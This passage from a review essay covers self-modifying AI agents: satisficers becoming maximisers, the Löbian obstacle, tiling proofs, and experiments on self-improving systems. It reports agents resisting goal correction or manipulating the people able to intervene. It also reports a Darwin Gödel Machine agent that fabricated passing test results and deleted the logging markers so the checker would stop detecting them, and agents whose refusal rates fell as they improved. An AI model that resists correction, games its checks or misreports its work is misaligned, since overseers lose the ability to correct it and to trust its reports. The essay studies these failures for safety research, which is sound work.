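which is below its target. A maximiser would hold out for 10 and expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. Rewriting itself as a maximiser meets the target, and staying a satisficer doesn't. An agent that could commit to a whole strategy in advance wouldn't need the rewrite, but only because it would already plan to refuse the 9, as a maximiser would.

One critic said that the problem comes from leaving the limit out of the utility function. If the agent gets no utility from paperclips beyond the ninth, it gains nothing by becoming an unlimited maximiser. Armstrong agreed, but pointed out that this agent is already a maximiser, with a bounded utility function, and might use up resources by counting its paperclips over and over. They concluded that they disagreed mainly about what "satisficer" means.

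A satisficer, an agent that accepts any good enough plan, can rewrite itself as a maximiser without breaking its own rule, so "is not a maximiser" is not an invariant. Goal preservation doesn't prevent this, because the rewrite removes the agent's restraint without changing its utility function or how it ranks outcomes.

The restraint therefore has to apply to successors too. A stricter rule, R, would accept a plan only if the plan is worth at least 10 and every agent it creates, including the edited version of the original, follows R and is not a maximiser.

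| Plan | Expected value | Allowed by "at least 10"? | Allowed if only the agent itself may not be a maximiser? | Allowed by R? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay the same | 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Become a maximiser | 1,000,000 | Yes | No | No |
| Stay the same but build a maximiser | 1,000,000 | Yes | Yes | No |

"Is not a maximiser and follows R" is an invariant as long as the agent applies R correctly. To do that, the agent must recognise a maximiser from its code, and no algorithm can do this in every case. In practice, R would have to reject any successor that came without a proof that it complies. Armstrong calls such a ban very tricky to program. One reader noted that a satisficer could build a self-replicating paperclip machine that isn't a maximiser of anything but is still extremely dangerous. The rule should therefore forbid destruction rather than maximising, which again raises the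 problem of defining destruction.

Another approach replaces the minimum with an exact target. The simplest agents in *aspiration based non maximizing ai agent designs* try to make the expected value of some quantity equal to a given number. An agent with a target of exactly 10 would reject a plan worth 1,000,000. But on its own, this rule would allow a plan that has a one in 100,000 chance of creating the maximiser and otherwise achieves nothing, because its expected value is also 10.

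### Losing the ability to learn from correction

The realistic agent's guarantee is a disadvantage for a company that isn't sure it has specified the right goal and may want to correct it later. As Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, an agent that judges every change by u₁ will resist attempts to replace u₁, even if u₁ contains a mistake. If designers intend the goal to improve as the agent learns about human values, the agent has a reason to turn itself into one that no longer learns.

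Clark treats people's power to override an agent as an obstacle for any agent that regards its goal as settled. Suppose a factory AI expects to fill 1,000 orders if people leave it alone, but there is a 5% chance they will change its goal before it fills any. It expects to fill 950, so it would give up as many as 50 orders to remove the risk. A goal of promoting human welfare would rule out killing everyone, but Clark argues it might not rule out manipulating the few people with the power to intervene. The incentive to prevent intervention can reverse if the agent is uncertain about its goal and sees a correction as useful information.

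An agent that resists nobody can also lose the ability to learn. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) describe a tension between utility and learning, in which changes that raise an agent's score on the evidence it has can leave it unable to generalise from new evidence.

They measure flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that a family of prediction rules can label in every possible way. In one of their examples, the agent sorts numbers between −1 and 1 into two classes by whether a polynomial is positive or negative, and it may raise the polynomial's degree whenever that improves its score. Polynomials of degree up to d have a VC dimension of d + 1. Suppose the agent uses these polynomials to learn from 20 human corrections, each stating whether a particular action is acceptable. Once d reaches 19, the agent can match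 any 20 answers perfectly, even random ones, so a perfect match is no evidence that it will judge the next action correctly.

Wang and colleagues prove that an agent can keep learning reliably from limited data, whatever the source of the data, if and only if the set of all rules its self-modifications could reach has a limited VC dimension. Limiting each version separately isn't enough. A version with only one fixed rule has a VC dimension of zero, but an agent that can switch to any such version can label any set of cases in any way, so the VC dimension of the rules it could reach has no limit.

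The proposed remedy is a gate with two tests. A change must reduce the error on separate validation data by at least 2ε + τ, where ε allows for sampling error and τ is the smallest real improvement worth accepting. The new rules must also belong to a family, fixed in advance, with a VC dimension of at most K. With high probability, each accepted change then reduces the true error by at least τ. If the error starts at 30%, the best rule in the family has an error of 10% and τ is two percentage points, the gate can accept at most ten changes.

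The validation test can be hard to pass because ε is roughly proportional to √(K/n), where n is the number of validation cases. Ignoring constants, if K is 100 and n is 10,000, ε is about 0.1, so a change would have to reduce the error by more than 20 percentage points. The guarantee also fails if the agent can weaken the gate, and Wang and colleagues don't claim to have solved that problem.

They also prove that some agents will destroy their own ability to learn, but the proof assumes a utility function that directly rewards greater flexibility. For other agents, the theorem shows only that they could do so if nothing limits their flexibility.

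*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, a later paper by Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), calls the ability to go on learning from correction "teachability". An agent that learns from both task rewards and human corrections can lose this ability by repeatedly reducing the weight it gives to corrections. If each of ten modifications halves that weight, people would need 1,024 times as much correction to have the original effect. The agent might perform its usual tasks as well as before, so ordinary tests would not reveal the change.

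The experimental evidence for this is weak so far. Wang and colleagues trained a small classifier on artificial data, once up to a fixed limit and once well past it. Accuracy was almost the same, at 91.7% and 91.5%. They then gave both versions the same correction, which improved accuracy on related cases by 0.50 percentage points for the first and 0.44 for the second. But the spread in each figure was more than 0.3 points, much larger than the difference between them. The classifier also didn't choose its own modifications, so the experiment tested the effect of longer training, not whether an agent would make itself harder to teach.

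A loss of teachability matters most for the non-destruction property if the specification is wrong or incomplete. An agent with a sound gate and the right specification would stay harmless even if nobody could teach it anything. But if the specification omitted the energy used by successors, people would need to correct the agent before it built too many successors.

### A paperclip maximiser that declines to grow

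Uncertainty about successors might also restrain a destructive agent. In Gans's model, agents differ in strength, and a stronger agent can take everything a weaker one owns. A paperclip AI starts with no strength but can use resources to gain it. If each increase in strength uses fewer resources than it lets the AI seize, the AI keeps gaining strength until it is stronger than every human and has taken everything. For example, it might use 50 units of resources to become stronger than a group of people who own 100.

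Gans then adds two assumptions. An AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and it can gain power only through an AI that specialises in gaining power. That specialist would pursue power rather than paperclips, and would be stronger than the AI that switched it on. The paperclip AI therefore never switches it on, because the specialist would take its resources and leave it with no paperclips, whereas it would have some if the specialist stayed off.

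In Gans's argument, the paperclip-making AI does switch on AIs that do research, because they gain no power and it can withhold resources from them. It might learn from their research how to make paperclips from new materials, but it would have to trade for those materials. Gans concludes that people would be no worse off.

Gans argues that giving the specialist the goal of fetching resources for the paperclip AI would not solve this problem, because the specialist could never be certain that it had finished and would keep gathering power and using up resources that could have become paperclips. But Gans accepts that the argument fails if an AI can gain power by changing itself while binding its later self to its original goal. In that case, the AI takes everything, as it did before the two extra assumptions.

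Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent is an AI of that kind. If goals reliably survive self-modification, a good AI can improve itself without becoming bad, but a paperclip maximiser can also improve itself and keep its goal. If they don't, the paperclip maximiser has a reason not to improve itself, but nobody can rely on the good AI's successors to be good.

The two cases are not equally sensitive to doubt, because Gans's AI is certain to lose control of the specialist. Suppose instead that the paperclip AI can make 100 paperclips by itself, and that a specialist would either bring it enough material for a million or leave it with none. A maximiser would switch the specialist on if the chance of success were even slightly above one in 10,000. A company that wanted the non-destruction property could not accept a nearly 9,999 in 10,000 chance of losing control of a successor.

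## Whether an agent can prove its successors safe

A self-modifying agent has to prove at every rewrite that its invariant will still hold. People might check the first few proofs, but after that the agent's own gate decides which successors to accept. The proof is easy if the successor's restraint is simple. For example, the purchasing program can prove by ordinary arithmetic that a new check blocks any order that would take r above 100. The proof is much harder if the successor decides what to do by looking for proofs that its actions are safe, because the agent then has to show that whatever the successor proves is true.

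The agent usually can't avoid this by examining the successor's actions one at a time. An agent that could foresee everything its successor would do would gain little by building it. *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers didn't know which moves it would make, but they expected it to play well because they understood how it searched for moves. Vingean reflection, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, is reasoning of this kind about a mind whose exact outputs the reasoner can't predict, especially a mind much like the reasoner's own. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a paper on the subject by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares. The institute's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* by Soares and Fallenstein, lists Vingean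 reflection among four problems in designing highly reliable agents.

### Löb's theorem

Let T be a theory that includes ordinary arithmetic, and write T ⊢ φ if T proves the statement φ. Proofs are strings of symbols, so T can also reason about its own proofs. Write □φ for the statement that T proves φ. In 1955 Martin Löb showed that

if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

In words, a theory can prove "if φ has a proof, then φ is true" only when it can already prove φ.

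To see why, suppose T ⊢ □φ → φ. Logicians know how to construct a sentence L that refers to its own provability, so that T proves

L ↔ (□L → φ).

The argument then has four steps:

1. If T proved L, it could verify that proof and so prove □L as well. From L and □L it could prove φ. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so T ⊢ □L → □φ.
2. Combining this with the assumption gives T ⊢ □L → φ.
3. But L is equivalent to □L → φ, so T ⊢ L.
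4. T can verify the proof of L, which gives T ⊢ □L, and step 2 then gives T ⊢ φ.

If φ is "0 = 1", the assumption amounts to T proving its own consistency. Löb's theorem then implies that T proves 0 = 1. So no consistent theory of this kind can prove itself consistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose a factory AI reasons in T and performs an action *a* only after proving Safe(a), the statement that *a* never leads to destruction. It wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same theory. By reading the successor's code, the AI can prove

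the successor performs a → □Safe(a).

To conclude that the successor's actions are safe, it also needs

□Safe(a) → Safe(a)

for every action *a*. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this for a particular action only if it also proves that action safe. If T proved it for every action, T would prove every action safe, including dismantling the power grid to make paperclips.

So if T proves only true statements, there are actions for which it can't prove the second line. The AI then can't use this argument to approve its successor, even though both follow the same rule. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described this difficulty in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, whereas this obstacle can arise with a single successor whose code the AI understands completely.

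The derivation doesn't depend on what "safe" means. It works equally well if Safe(a) means that *a* benefits humanity, uses less than 100 units of steel or involves nothing green. Replacing friendliness with the non-destruction property therefore doesn't remove the obstacle, although the narrower property makes one of the ways round it easier.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) works through the obstacle for an agent with two parts. An untrusted suggester proposes an action and a proof that the action's expected utility is at least that of a fallback. A verifier checks the proof, and the agent takes the fallback if the proof fails. If the fallback is to do nothing, the agent is unlikely to destroy the world, however unreliable the suggester is.

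To justify replacing itself with another agent of this design, the agent has to show that the replacement will work as described, that the new fallback is at least as good as the old one, and that anything the new verifier accepts is true. The agent may be able to prove the first two, which are claims about the world. If T could prove the third about itself, Löb's theorem would imply that T proves every action at least as good as the new fallback, which would make the fallback provably the worst policy available.

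Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving the rewrite useful, meets the same obstacle when the new machine uses the same axioms. It must also prove that rewriting is strictly better than continuing as it is, which creates a second problem. The machine can't prove its own axioms consistent, and if they are inconsistent, it might accept any rewrite, including, by luck, the best possible one. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the machine can't rule this out, so it can't prove that any rewrite is better than staying the same.

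### Programs that like chocolate

*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, a forum post from 2017, reduces the problem to a small game. Somebody asks a program X whether it would like chocolate, or shows it the source code of another program Y and asks whether it accepts Y as its successor. X wins if it says yes to chocolate, and so does every successor it accepts, every successor those programs accept, and so on. Saying yes to chocolate stands for being harmless. Every program can also find out instantly whether a statement has a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers.

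The programs in the table all say yes to chocolate. They differ only in which successors they accept.

| Program X | Accepts Y if | Does X win? | Does X accept a copy of itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuser | Never | Yes | No |
| Copier | Y has the same source code as X | Yes | Yes |
| Prover | PA proves that Y wins | Yes | No |
| Conditional | PA proves "if X wins, then Y wins" | No | Yes |
| Step Counter | PA proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X | Yes | Yes |
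| Subset | PA proves that Y says yes to chocolate and accepts only programs that X accepts | Yes | Yes |

The Refuser can never improve, and the Copier would reject a version of itself with one comment added. The Prover looks more useful, but the Löbian obstacle makes it reject itself. If PA proved that the Prover wins, it would also prove that the Prover accepts only winners. PA would therefore prove, for every Y, that "if PA proves that Y wins, then Y wins". By Löb's theorem, PA would then prove that every program wins, including one that refuses chocolate.

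The Conditional (X) accepts a program Y exactly when PA proves the statement "if X wins, then Y wins." It accepts itself, since "if X wins, then X wins" is trivial, but it also accepts every other program. A winner accepts only winners, so if X accepts Y, the statement must be true. PA can prove this, and X accepts Y only if the statement is provable, so PA proves that the statement is true if it is provable. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves the statement itself, so X accepts Y regardless of what Y does.

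*Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency* (2025) describes a related hazard for systems that certify claims such as "this model is safe". If such a system can prove that a claim would be correct once accepted, it will end up accepting the claim, and an attacker could construct a claim that meets this condition.

The Step Counter avoids the Conditional's mistake by counting steps. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, and so on. X accepts chocolate, so it can't lose in one step. If PA proves only truths, no successor that X accepts can lose in one step either, so X can't lose in two. Its successors then can't lose in two steps, and the induction continues for every number of steps. The argument that defeated the Conditional doesn't work here, because a program that is safe for n + 1 steps guarantees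 only n safe steps for its successors, and the Step Counter needs a proof of n + 1.

The Subset program, which Wei Dai suggested, wins because X itself would accept every program later in the chain. But no successor can accept a program that X would reject, so even a later version with better mathematics couldn't approve a wider range of successors.

*Working through a small tiling result*, a post from 2025, changes what the program has to prove. It defines a program as good if it says yes to chocolate and every successor it accepts is provably good. Now let X accept exactly the programs that are provably good. To accept a copy of itself, X has to prove that

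□good(Y) → □good(Y)

for every Y, which is trivial. X never has to prove that its proofs are true. People who believe that the theory proves only truths can add this step themselves and conclude that every successor will say yes to chocolate.

The post acknowledges that this solution is brittle and that someone had suggested the idea 13 years earlier. The solution still rejects a program that accepts Y after proving only that a proof of Y's goodness exists, because deriving an actual proof from that would again require trusting the theory.

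### The procrastination paradox

A theory can include an axiom stating that whatever the theory proves is true, but by Löb's theorem such a theory is inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the danger with an agent whose only goal is that a certain button gets pressed, no matter when. At each step the agent can press the button or wait, and waiting leaves its code and situation unchanged.

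The agent reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or find a proof that the button will be pressed later. It concludes that the button will be pressed in either case, so it waits. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button.

An agent that reasons in ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, can't prove that its successor's proofs are true. It therefore can't justify waiting for its successor to press the button, so it presses the button itself. This limit, known as the Löbian obstacle, prevents a bad decision in this example, so simply giving agents more trust in their successors could make their decisions worse.

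Pressing the button is a liveness goal, meaning that no finite delay violates it. If the agent had to press it by noon, the last version before noon couldn't leave the job to a successor, and the informal argument for waiting would fail. Although the non-destruction property has no final task to put off, an agent could still postpone a precaution, such as fitting an energy meter to a new factory, if its specification set no deadline.

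### Ways round the obstacle and what they cost

An agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each Tₙ₊₁ consist of Tₙ plus axioms stating that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites the agent reaches T₀ and can't approve another successor this way. Starting higher only delays this. An agent that began at T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ and rewrote itself every second would reach T₀ in less than 12 days. Even an agent that began at an infinite level would run out after finitely many rewrites, because each successor must use a lower level and every such descent is finite. Each successor is also unable to prove some theorems that its predecessor could.

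Yudkowsky and Herreshoff tried having each theory trust the next one up instead, so that T₀ trusts T₁, T₁ trusts T₂ and so on for ever. The obvious version is inconsistent, because any proof in T₀ becomes a proof in T₁ if one adds 1 to every index, which lets T₀ conclude that its own proofs are true. They prevented this by allowing Tₙ to trust Tₙ₊₁ only if the number *n* doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction in a stronger theory, such as ZF set theory. T₀ can check this for any particular *n* but can't prove it for every *n*, so it can't show that its proofs carry over to T₁. However, T₀ then proves that ZF is inconsistent, which nearly all mathematicians believe is false.

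Fallenstein later found an infinite series of theories that prove only true statements, with

Tₙ ⊢ "if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ(k), then φ(k)"

for statements of the form "for every time ℓ, ψ(k, ℓ)", where a computer can check ψ for any given k and ℓ. Fallenstein and Soares give the example "up to time ℓ, the AI does not destroy the world". An agent that uses these theories can justify any number of rewrites.

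The narrow property has an advantage here because a safety property can be written as a claim that a program never does something. A consistent theory of this kind can't prove a false "never" claim about a program, so each theory only needs to prove that the next one is consistent. "The AI eventually cures cancer" can't be written as a "never" claim. The method extends to expected utility if the agent discounts the future, because events after a late enough time add almost nothing to the total. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, everything after the first 50 steps adds at most about half a per cent of the maximum. But the agent still needs a formal definition of destruction and a model of the world that a computer can run.

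Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper also presents a method of Fallenstein's, parametric polymorphism, which uses a counter. The method adds a symbol κ to the theory, which stands for a whole number that the theory doesn't specify, and an axiom:

if κ > 0 and the theory proves φ, then φ is true with κ − 1 in place of κ.

If the successor proves that its action is safe for κ steps, and κ is above zero, the agent can conclude that the action is safe for κ − 1 steps. Both use the same theory, so the successor's theory is no weaker than the agent's. People outside the system can see that the axioms remain true whatever number κ stands for, so the agent's reasoning holds for as many steps as they like. However, it is unclear what κ would mean to the agent or why a sensible agent would believe an axiom about it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff presented this as a technical demonstration, not as a design for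 a real agent's beliefs.

### Shorter proofs and working software

Real agents can use only proofs of limited length, which in principle offers a way around the obstacle. For any fixed *k*, T can go through every string of at most *k* symbols and so prove that if Safe(a) has a proof that short, then *a* is safe. This method is useless in practice, because with 50 different symbols there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of 100 symbols.

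Andrew Critch's bounded form of Löb's theorem limits the available shortcuts. Suppose T proves in general that, for every large enough *k*, if φ(k) has a proof of at most *k* symbols, then φ(k) is true. Then, by the theorem, φ(k) has such a proof for every large enough *k*. An agent with a general proof of this kind for every action could once again prove every action safe. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) strengthens the result by proving a version of one of Critch's assumptions about proof lengths.

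Nobody knows how large *k* has to be in practice. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists a related open problem: if the assumption in Löb's theorem has a proof of *k* symbols, how long must the shortest proof of the conclusion be? A formula with explicit constants would show whether the effect matters for proofs that a real machine could find.

In 2015 Fallenstein and the computer scientist Ramana Kumar put such reasoning into software by adding a rule to HOL4, a program for writing and checking proofs. The rule lets a user infer φ from a proof that φ is provable. They had to assume that an extremely large infinite set exists, which HOL4's usual axioms don't guarantee. Using the rule for a chain of successors requires an endless series of such sets.

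*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a working system in which a program can change the rules of the language it is written in. The system is a tower of interpreters (programs that run other programs), in which each level runs the one below. A proposed change must come with a proof, written in the proof language Lean, that it adds to the language without altering anything that already worked. In one example, a user made numbers behave as functions that multiply, so that (2 3 4) gave 24, while (+ 1 2) still gave 3. The system rejected a change that would have doubled every numerical result.

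The gates in Amin's tower can change too, but only with the approval of the gate one level up. The tower avoids the Löbian obstacle by keeping one trusted part, the program that checks the Lean proofs, separate and exempt from self-modification. Amin lists the theory of repeated changes to the gates among the open questions.

An agent could also settle for less than a complete proof. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited number of steps. This standard is much easier to meet, but the non-destruction property must hold indefinitely.

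### Agents that maximise expected utility

Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't automatically solve the problem. Fallenstein and Soares report that an early probabilistic system by Paul Christiano and colleagues ran into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. But Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport built on this in *Understanding Trust* (2025) to look for conditions under which an agent that maximises expected utility would not choose to modify itself.

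Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. An updateless agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that has already seen heads gains nothing by paying, so the usual decision theories tell it to refuse. Before the toss, however, being the kind of agent that pays is worth

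½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45.

An ordinary agent would therefore like to rewrite itself before the toss. An updateless agent pays anyway and has no need to.

The simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses its responses to all possible situations at once. Demski and colleagues assume that the world is fair, meaning that results depend on what the agent does and not on how it thinks. Any plan that involves self-modification is then matched by an equally good plan in which the agent acts the same way without modifying itself, so the agent never strictly prefers to self-modify. They find this unsatisfying because no realistic agent could work out all its responses in advance, and one that could would not need Vingean reflection.

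An agent that chooses one response at a time can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it presses a red or green button, forgets which, and then chooses again, knowing that this is its second turn. It gets $10 for green twice, $5 for red twice and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice was red with probability *q*, red is worth $5*q* on average and green is worth $10(1 − *q*), so it picks red whenever *q* is above ⅔. If it picks red both times, it gets $5, when it could have had $10 by rewriting itself beforehand to press green both times.

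Demski and colleagues prove that an agent of this kind never strictly prefers to modify itself if five assumptions hold:

- Each self-modification changes the response to exactly one situation and can't trigger another modification.
- Forcing a later response by self-modification is worth the same as giving that response without being forced.
- The agent knows that it will follow its decision rule, though not which actions the rule will select.
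- The best response in one situation stays the best when the agent takes its best response in another into account.
- The agent expects its later choice to be worth at least as much as the best option available.

They consider the last assumption rather strong, because it is like knowing how good your next chess move will be before knowing what it is. The agent must also be able to calculate expected values that involve its own future expectations, which requires a theory of probabilistic self-reference that nobody has yet made practical. Demski and colleagues call their results mathematical sketches.

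The theorem also does not establish the non-destruction property, and a better proof would not change this. Like the earlier results on goal preservation, the theorem holds for any utility function, including a paperclip maximiser's, and it allows a destructive modification that the agent considers exactly as good as making no change.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens the assumption about later choices. If the agent misjudges their value by at most ε, and the other assumptions hold, self-modification can look better to it by at most ε. Under further conditions, a learning agent's average error tends to zero. But this can happen even if the agent never stops making disastrous errors, as long as they become rare enough. For example, an agent that made one at steps 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on would have made only seven by step 1,000,000. One version of the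 result also requires the agent to try every combination of actions infinitely often, which is unacceptable if one of the actions destroys the world.

Demski has moved away from the Löbian approach. In a comment under *seeking collaborators*, Demski argues for proving safety properties of a whole system, and proving that they tile, rather than making an agent prove every action safe. The post itself mentions a limited tiling result for agents that use logical induction, and says that Demski knew of nobody else still working on tiling. Logical induction is a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Demski's later *understanding trust project update* describes a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, as an incremental improvement.

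### How people manage without such proofs

Parents raise children and firms appoint new chief executives without proving that their successors will reason correctly. In the discussion under *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, one participant said that Löb's theorem has little bearing on humans because they don't modify themselves so extensively. Another argued that a self-improving AI might just as well resemble the Chinese economy, or a chess program that adjusts how it evaluates positions. If there were 10¹⁰ equally plausible models of future AI, work on any one of them would probably be irrelevant, so researchers might do better to wait until they knew what advanced AI looked like.

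Yudkowsky replied that a first formal model is valuable because it lets people state exactly what it can't do. A paper showing how one economy could build another while keeping its basic values fixed would be interesting for the same reason. The post compares the research to describing a perfect chess player with unlimited computing power. That description is far from Deep Blue, but anyone who couldn't give it would be too confused about chess to build a real chess computer.

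The critic had a point about which models would matter, since today's leading AI systems are neural networks that don't choose their actions by searching for proofs. But the human examples don't give a company the guarantee it wants. Firms sometimes appoint bad chief executives, and the firms survive partly because their boards can dismiss those executives. A company may be unable to dismiss a successor AI that controls the power grid. A firm also appoints a chief executive only every few years, whereas an AI might replace itself thousands of times a day.

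A company can often avoid the Löbian obstacle by keeping the theory and the proof checker fixed while everything else changes. The agent then only has to prove that each successor still submits its proposals to the same checker, which is a fact about the successor's code. The people who approve the arrangement must themselves believe that the theory proves only truths. No successor can adopt stronger axioms under this arrangement, though proofs about ordinary software rarely need them.

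A reader of *seeking collaborators* preferred research that assumes this sort of fixed outer level, where the learning procedure stays the same while the AI it produces becomes very powerful. Demski replied that if nobody understands the algorithm the AI has learned, nobody can rule out that it contains inner agents with their own views about self-improvement. A fixed checker would stop such an agent only if the agent could not act or build a successor without going through the checker.

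## What existing self-improving systems show

The agents in the proofs choose each modification by working out its consequences. Today's self-improving systems mostly make a change and then test it, so the proofs may not apply to them. But people can run these systems and count how often they go wrong.

### Self-modification in late 2026

An AI agent usually consists of a language model and the prompts, notes, tools and procedures around it. Most self-modifying agents rewrite those other parts and leave the model unchanged, though some systems also retrain a model on data it generated. At leading laboratories, AI writes most of the code under human direction, which is a slower way for AI to help build its successors.

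*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems that keep their changes from systems that also revise how they make and approve later changes. Many current systems do only the first.

The experiments are also short. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists one coding agent that edited itself 15 times and raised its success rate on 50 programming tasks from 17% to a peak of 53%. MASS, which also retrains its model, went through two cycles. Hyperagents, which can edit its own improvement procedure, ran for 100 iterations. Even if each modification had a one in a thousand chance of causing a catastrophe, there would be about a 90% chance of getting through 100 modifications without one. The absence of catastrophe over so few steps is therefore weak evidence that a long chain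 of successors would be safe.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine must prove that a rewrite will help before making it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) drop this requirement in *Darwin Gödel Machine* because they think such proofs are impossible in practice for changes to a coding agent. For example, a new testing tool might help one agent and hinder another.

Their system starts with a single coding agent, which is a language model plus a small Python program that lets the model run commands and edit files. Each iteration then has four steps:

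1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The new agent attempts some programming tasks, starting with ten. Stronger agents get more tasks.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

An agent can therefore join the archive with a lower score than its parent, in case later edits build on it. The best agent's ancestry included two such drops in score. The theorems about goal preservation assume an agent that picks the best successor it can, or nearly the best, so none of them describes this process.

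After 80 iterations, the success rate on SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real Python projects, had risen from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Some gains came from simple edits, such as letting the agent view part of a file instead of all of it, or make several attempts and choose the best. The gains also carried over to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model the system had not used during the run. With that model, the original agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the final agent solved 59.5%.

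*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes later systems in the same line. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by measuring how productive a whole branch of descendants is, and Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while it works.

In another run, the score rose without the intended improvement. The language model sometimes made up a tool call and its results, writing that every test had passed when it had run none. Zhang and colleagues gave the system the task of fixing this. Their program added markers to the log whenever a tool ran, and a checker searched the model's own text for the same markers. Finding them there would show that the model was imitating a tool call. They hid the checker's code from the agents.

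One agent reached the perfect score of 2 after only two modifications by removing the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The model could still invent tool results, but the checker could no longer detect them. Another agent scored 1.67 without removing that code, partly by deleting invented results from the output. Zhang and colleagues found that cheating was more common when agents could see the checking code, but hiding the code did not prevent it.

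The purchasing program would fail in the same way if its planner could not modify the check but could reset the counter *r*. Protecting a check therefore requires protecting everything it reads.

### Gates that fail by accident

An acceptance test can also fail without any cheating. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a self-improving detector of faked medical images whose acceptance test contained a five-character mistake. The mistake made the old and new versions tie on every proposal, and because a tie counted as a pass, every change was accepted for a whole batch of runs. Final accuracy was 17.5 percentage points lower than with a working test. The main evaluation used different code and did not reveal the mistake.

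An agent that chooses its own test can do even worse. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai et al., 2026) reports a case from SEAR, a simulated robot system. In one run, the agent saved a program for judging whether later attempts had succeeded. The program passed 699 attempts and was wrong about 91% of them. That run ended with a success rate of 4.6%, while two sibling runs without the program reached 15.5% and 23.6%. Three runs are too few to show how much of the difference the program caused, but its error rate alone makes it too unreliable to use as a gate.

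Collecting more of the same evidence doesn't always help a verifier tell safe updates from unsafe ones. *DoppelVet* (2026) considers two updates, only one of them safe, that give a system's verifier exactly the same readings. A gate that relies on those readings has to accept both or reject both, wherever its threshold is set.

*Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) tested whether agents notice when something goes wrong after deployment. Agents wrote programs for five kinds of task, including playing arcade games and managing a simulated computing service. In some versions they also had to write checks on the assumptions behind their programs. The experimenters then changed the environment, for example by altering what an action did, and counted a failure whenever a program kept less than half its original score.

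With OpenAI's Codex as the author, the checks missed 52% to 89% of failures in four of the five domains. In the fifth, a survival game, they caught all eight failures. Codex could usually repair the failures once someone ran it again, even without being told what had changed. It fixed 69 of the 77 unreported failures in one game and all 92 in two other domains.

When Cao and colleagues told Codex that its checks were the only thing that would call it back, the share of missed failures with new programs fell from 69% to 6% in the game Seaquest and from 95% to zero in a set of office-style tasks. Three open models still missed 84% to 100%. This suggests that a company can get much better checks from a strong model by explaining what they are for. But a check that detects a failure after it happens is useful only if people can still repair the damage, and they may be unable to if a factory AI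 has already taken apart the power grid.

### Whether safety survives repeated improvement

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested agents that improve by retraining their models, accumulating memories, making tools or reorganising their procedures. None of these methods aims to make an agent less safe. Two of the experiments measured how often an agent refused to write harmful code, and how often harmful requests succeeded, before and after it improved at programming:

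| What changed | Length | Refusals before | Refusals after | Harmful successes before | Harmful successes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lessons from past programming work | 3 rounds | 99.4% | 54.4% | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| The procedure for combining answers | 20 iterations | 36.3% | 5.6% | 54.4% | 83.1% |

The seemingly harmless new procedure in the second row produces three answers and combines them, but it tended to favour the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request could be the most dangerous one. In the first row, telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules brought the refusal rate back up to 66.9%, still well below its original level.

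Retraining also gradually reduced safety in every model that trained on its own data. Memory could cause a sudden decline. A simulated customer-service agent behaved steadily through round 50, so a company that stopped testing then would have missed the problem. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent granted an unreasonable refund and got a high rating. It learned that refunds bring good ratings, and by round 60 its safety had collapsed.

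In the tool experiment, eight models attempted 25 pairs of tasks. A model could make a tool for the first task and reuse it in the second, where security mattered. On average, 65.5% of attempts at the second task were unsafe. This is a failure rate rather than a measured decline, so by itself it doesn't show that self-improvement made the agents worse.

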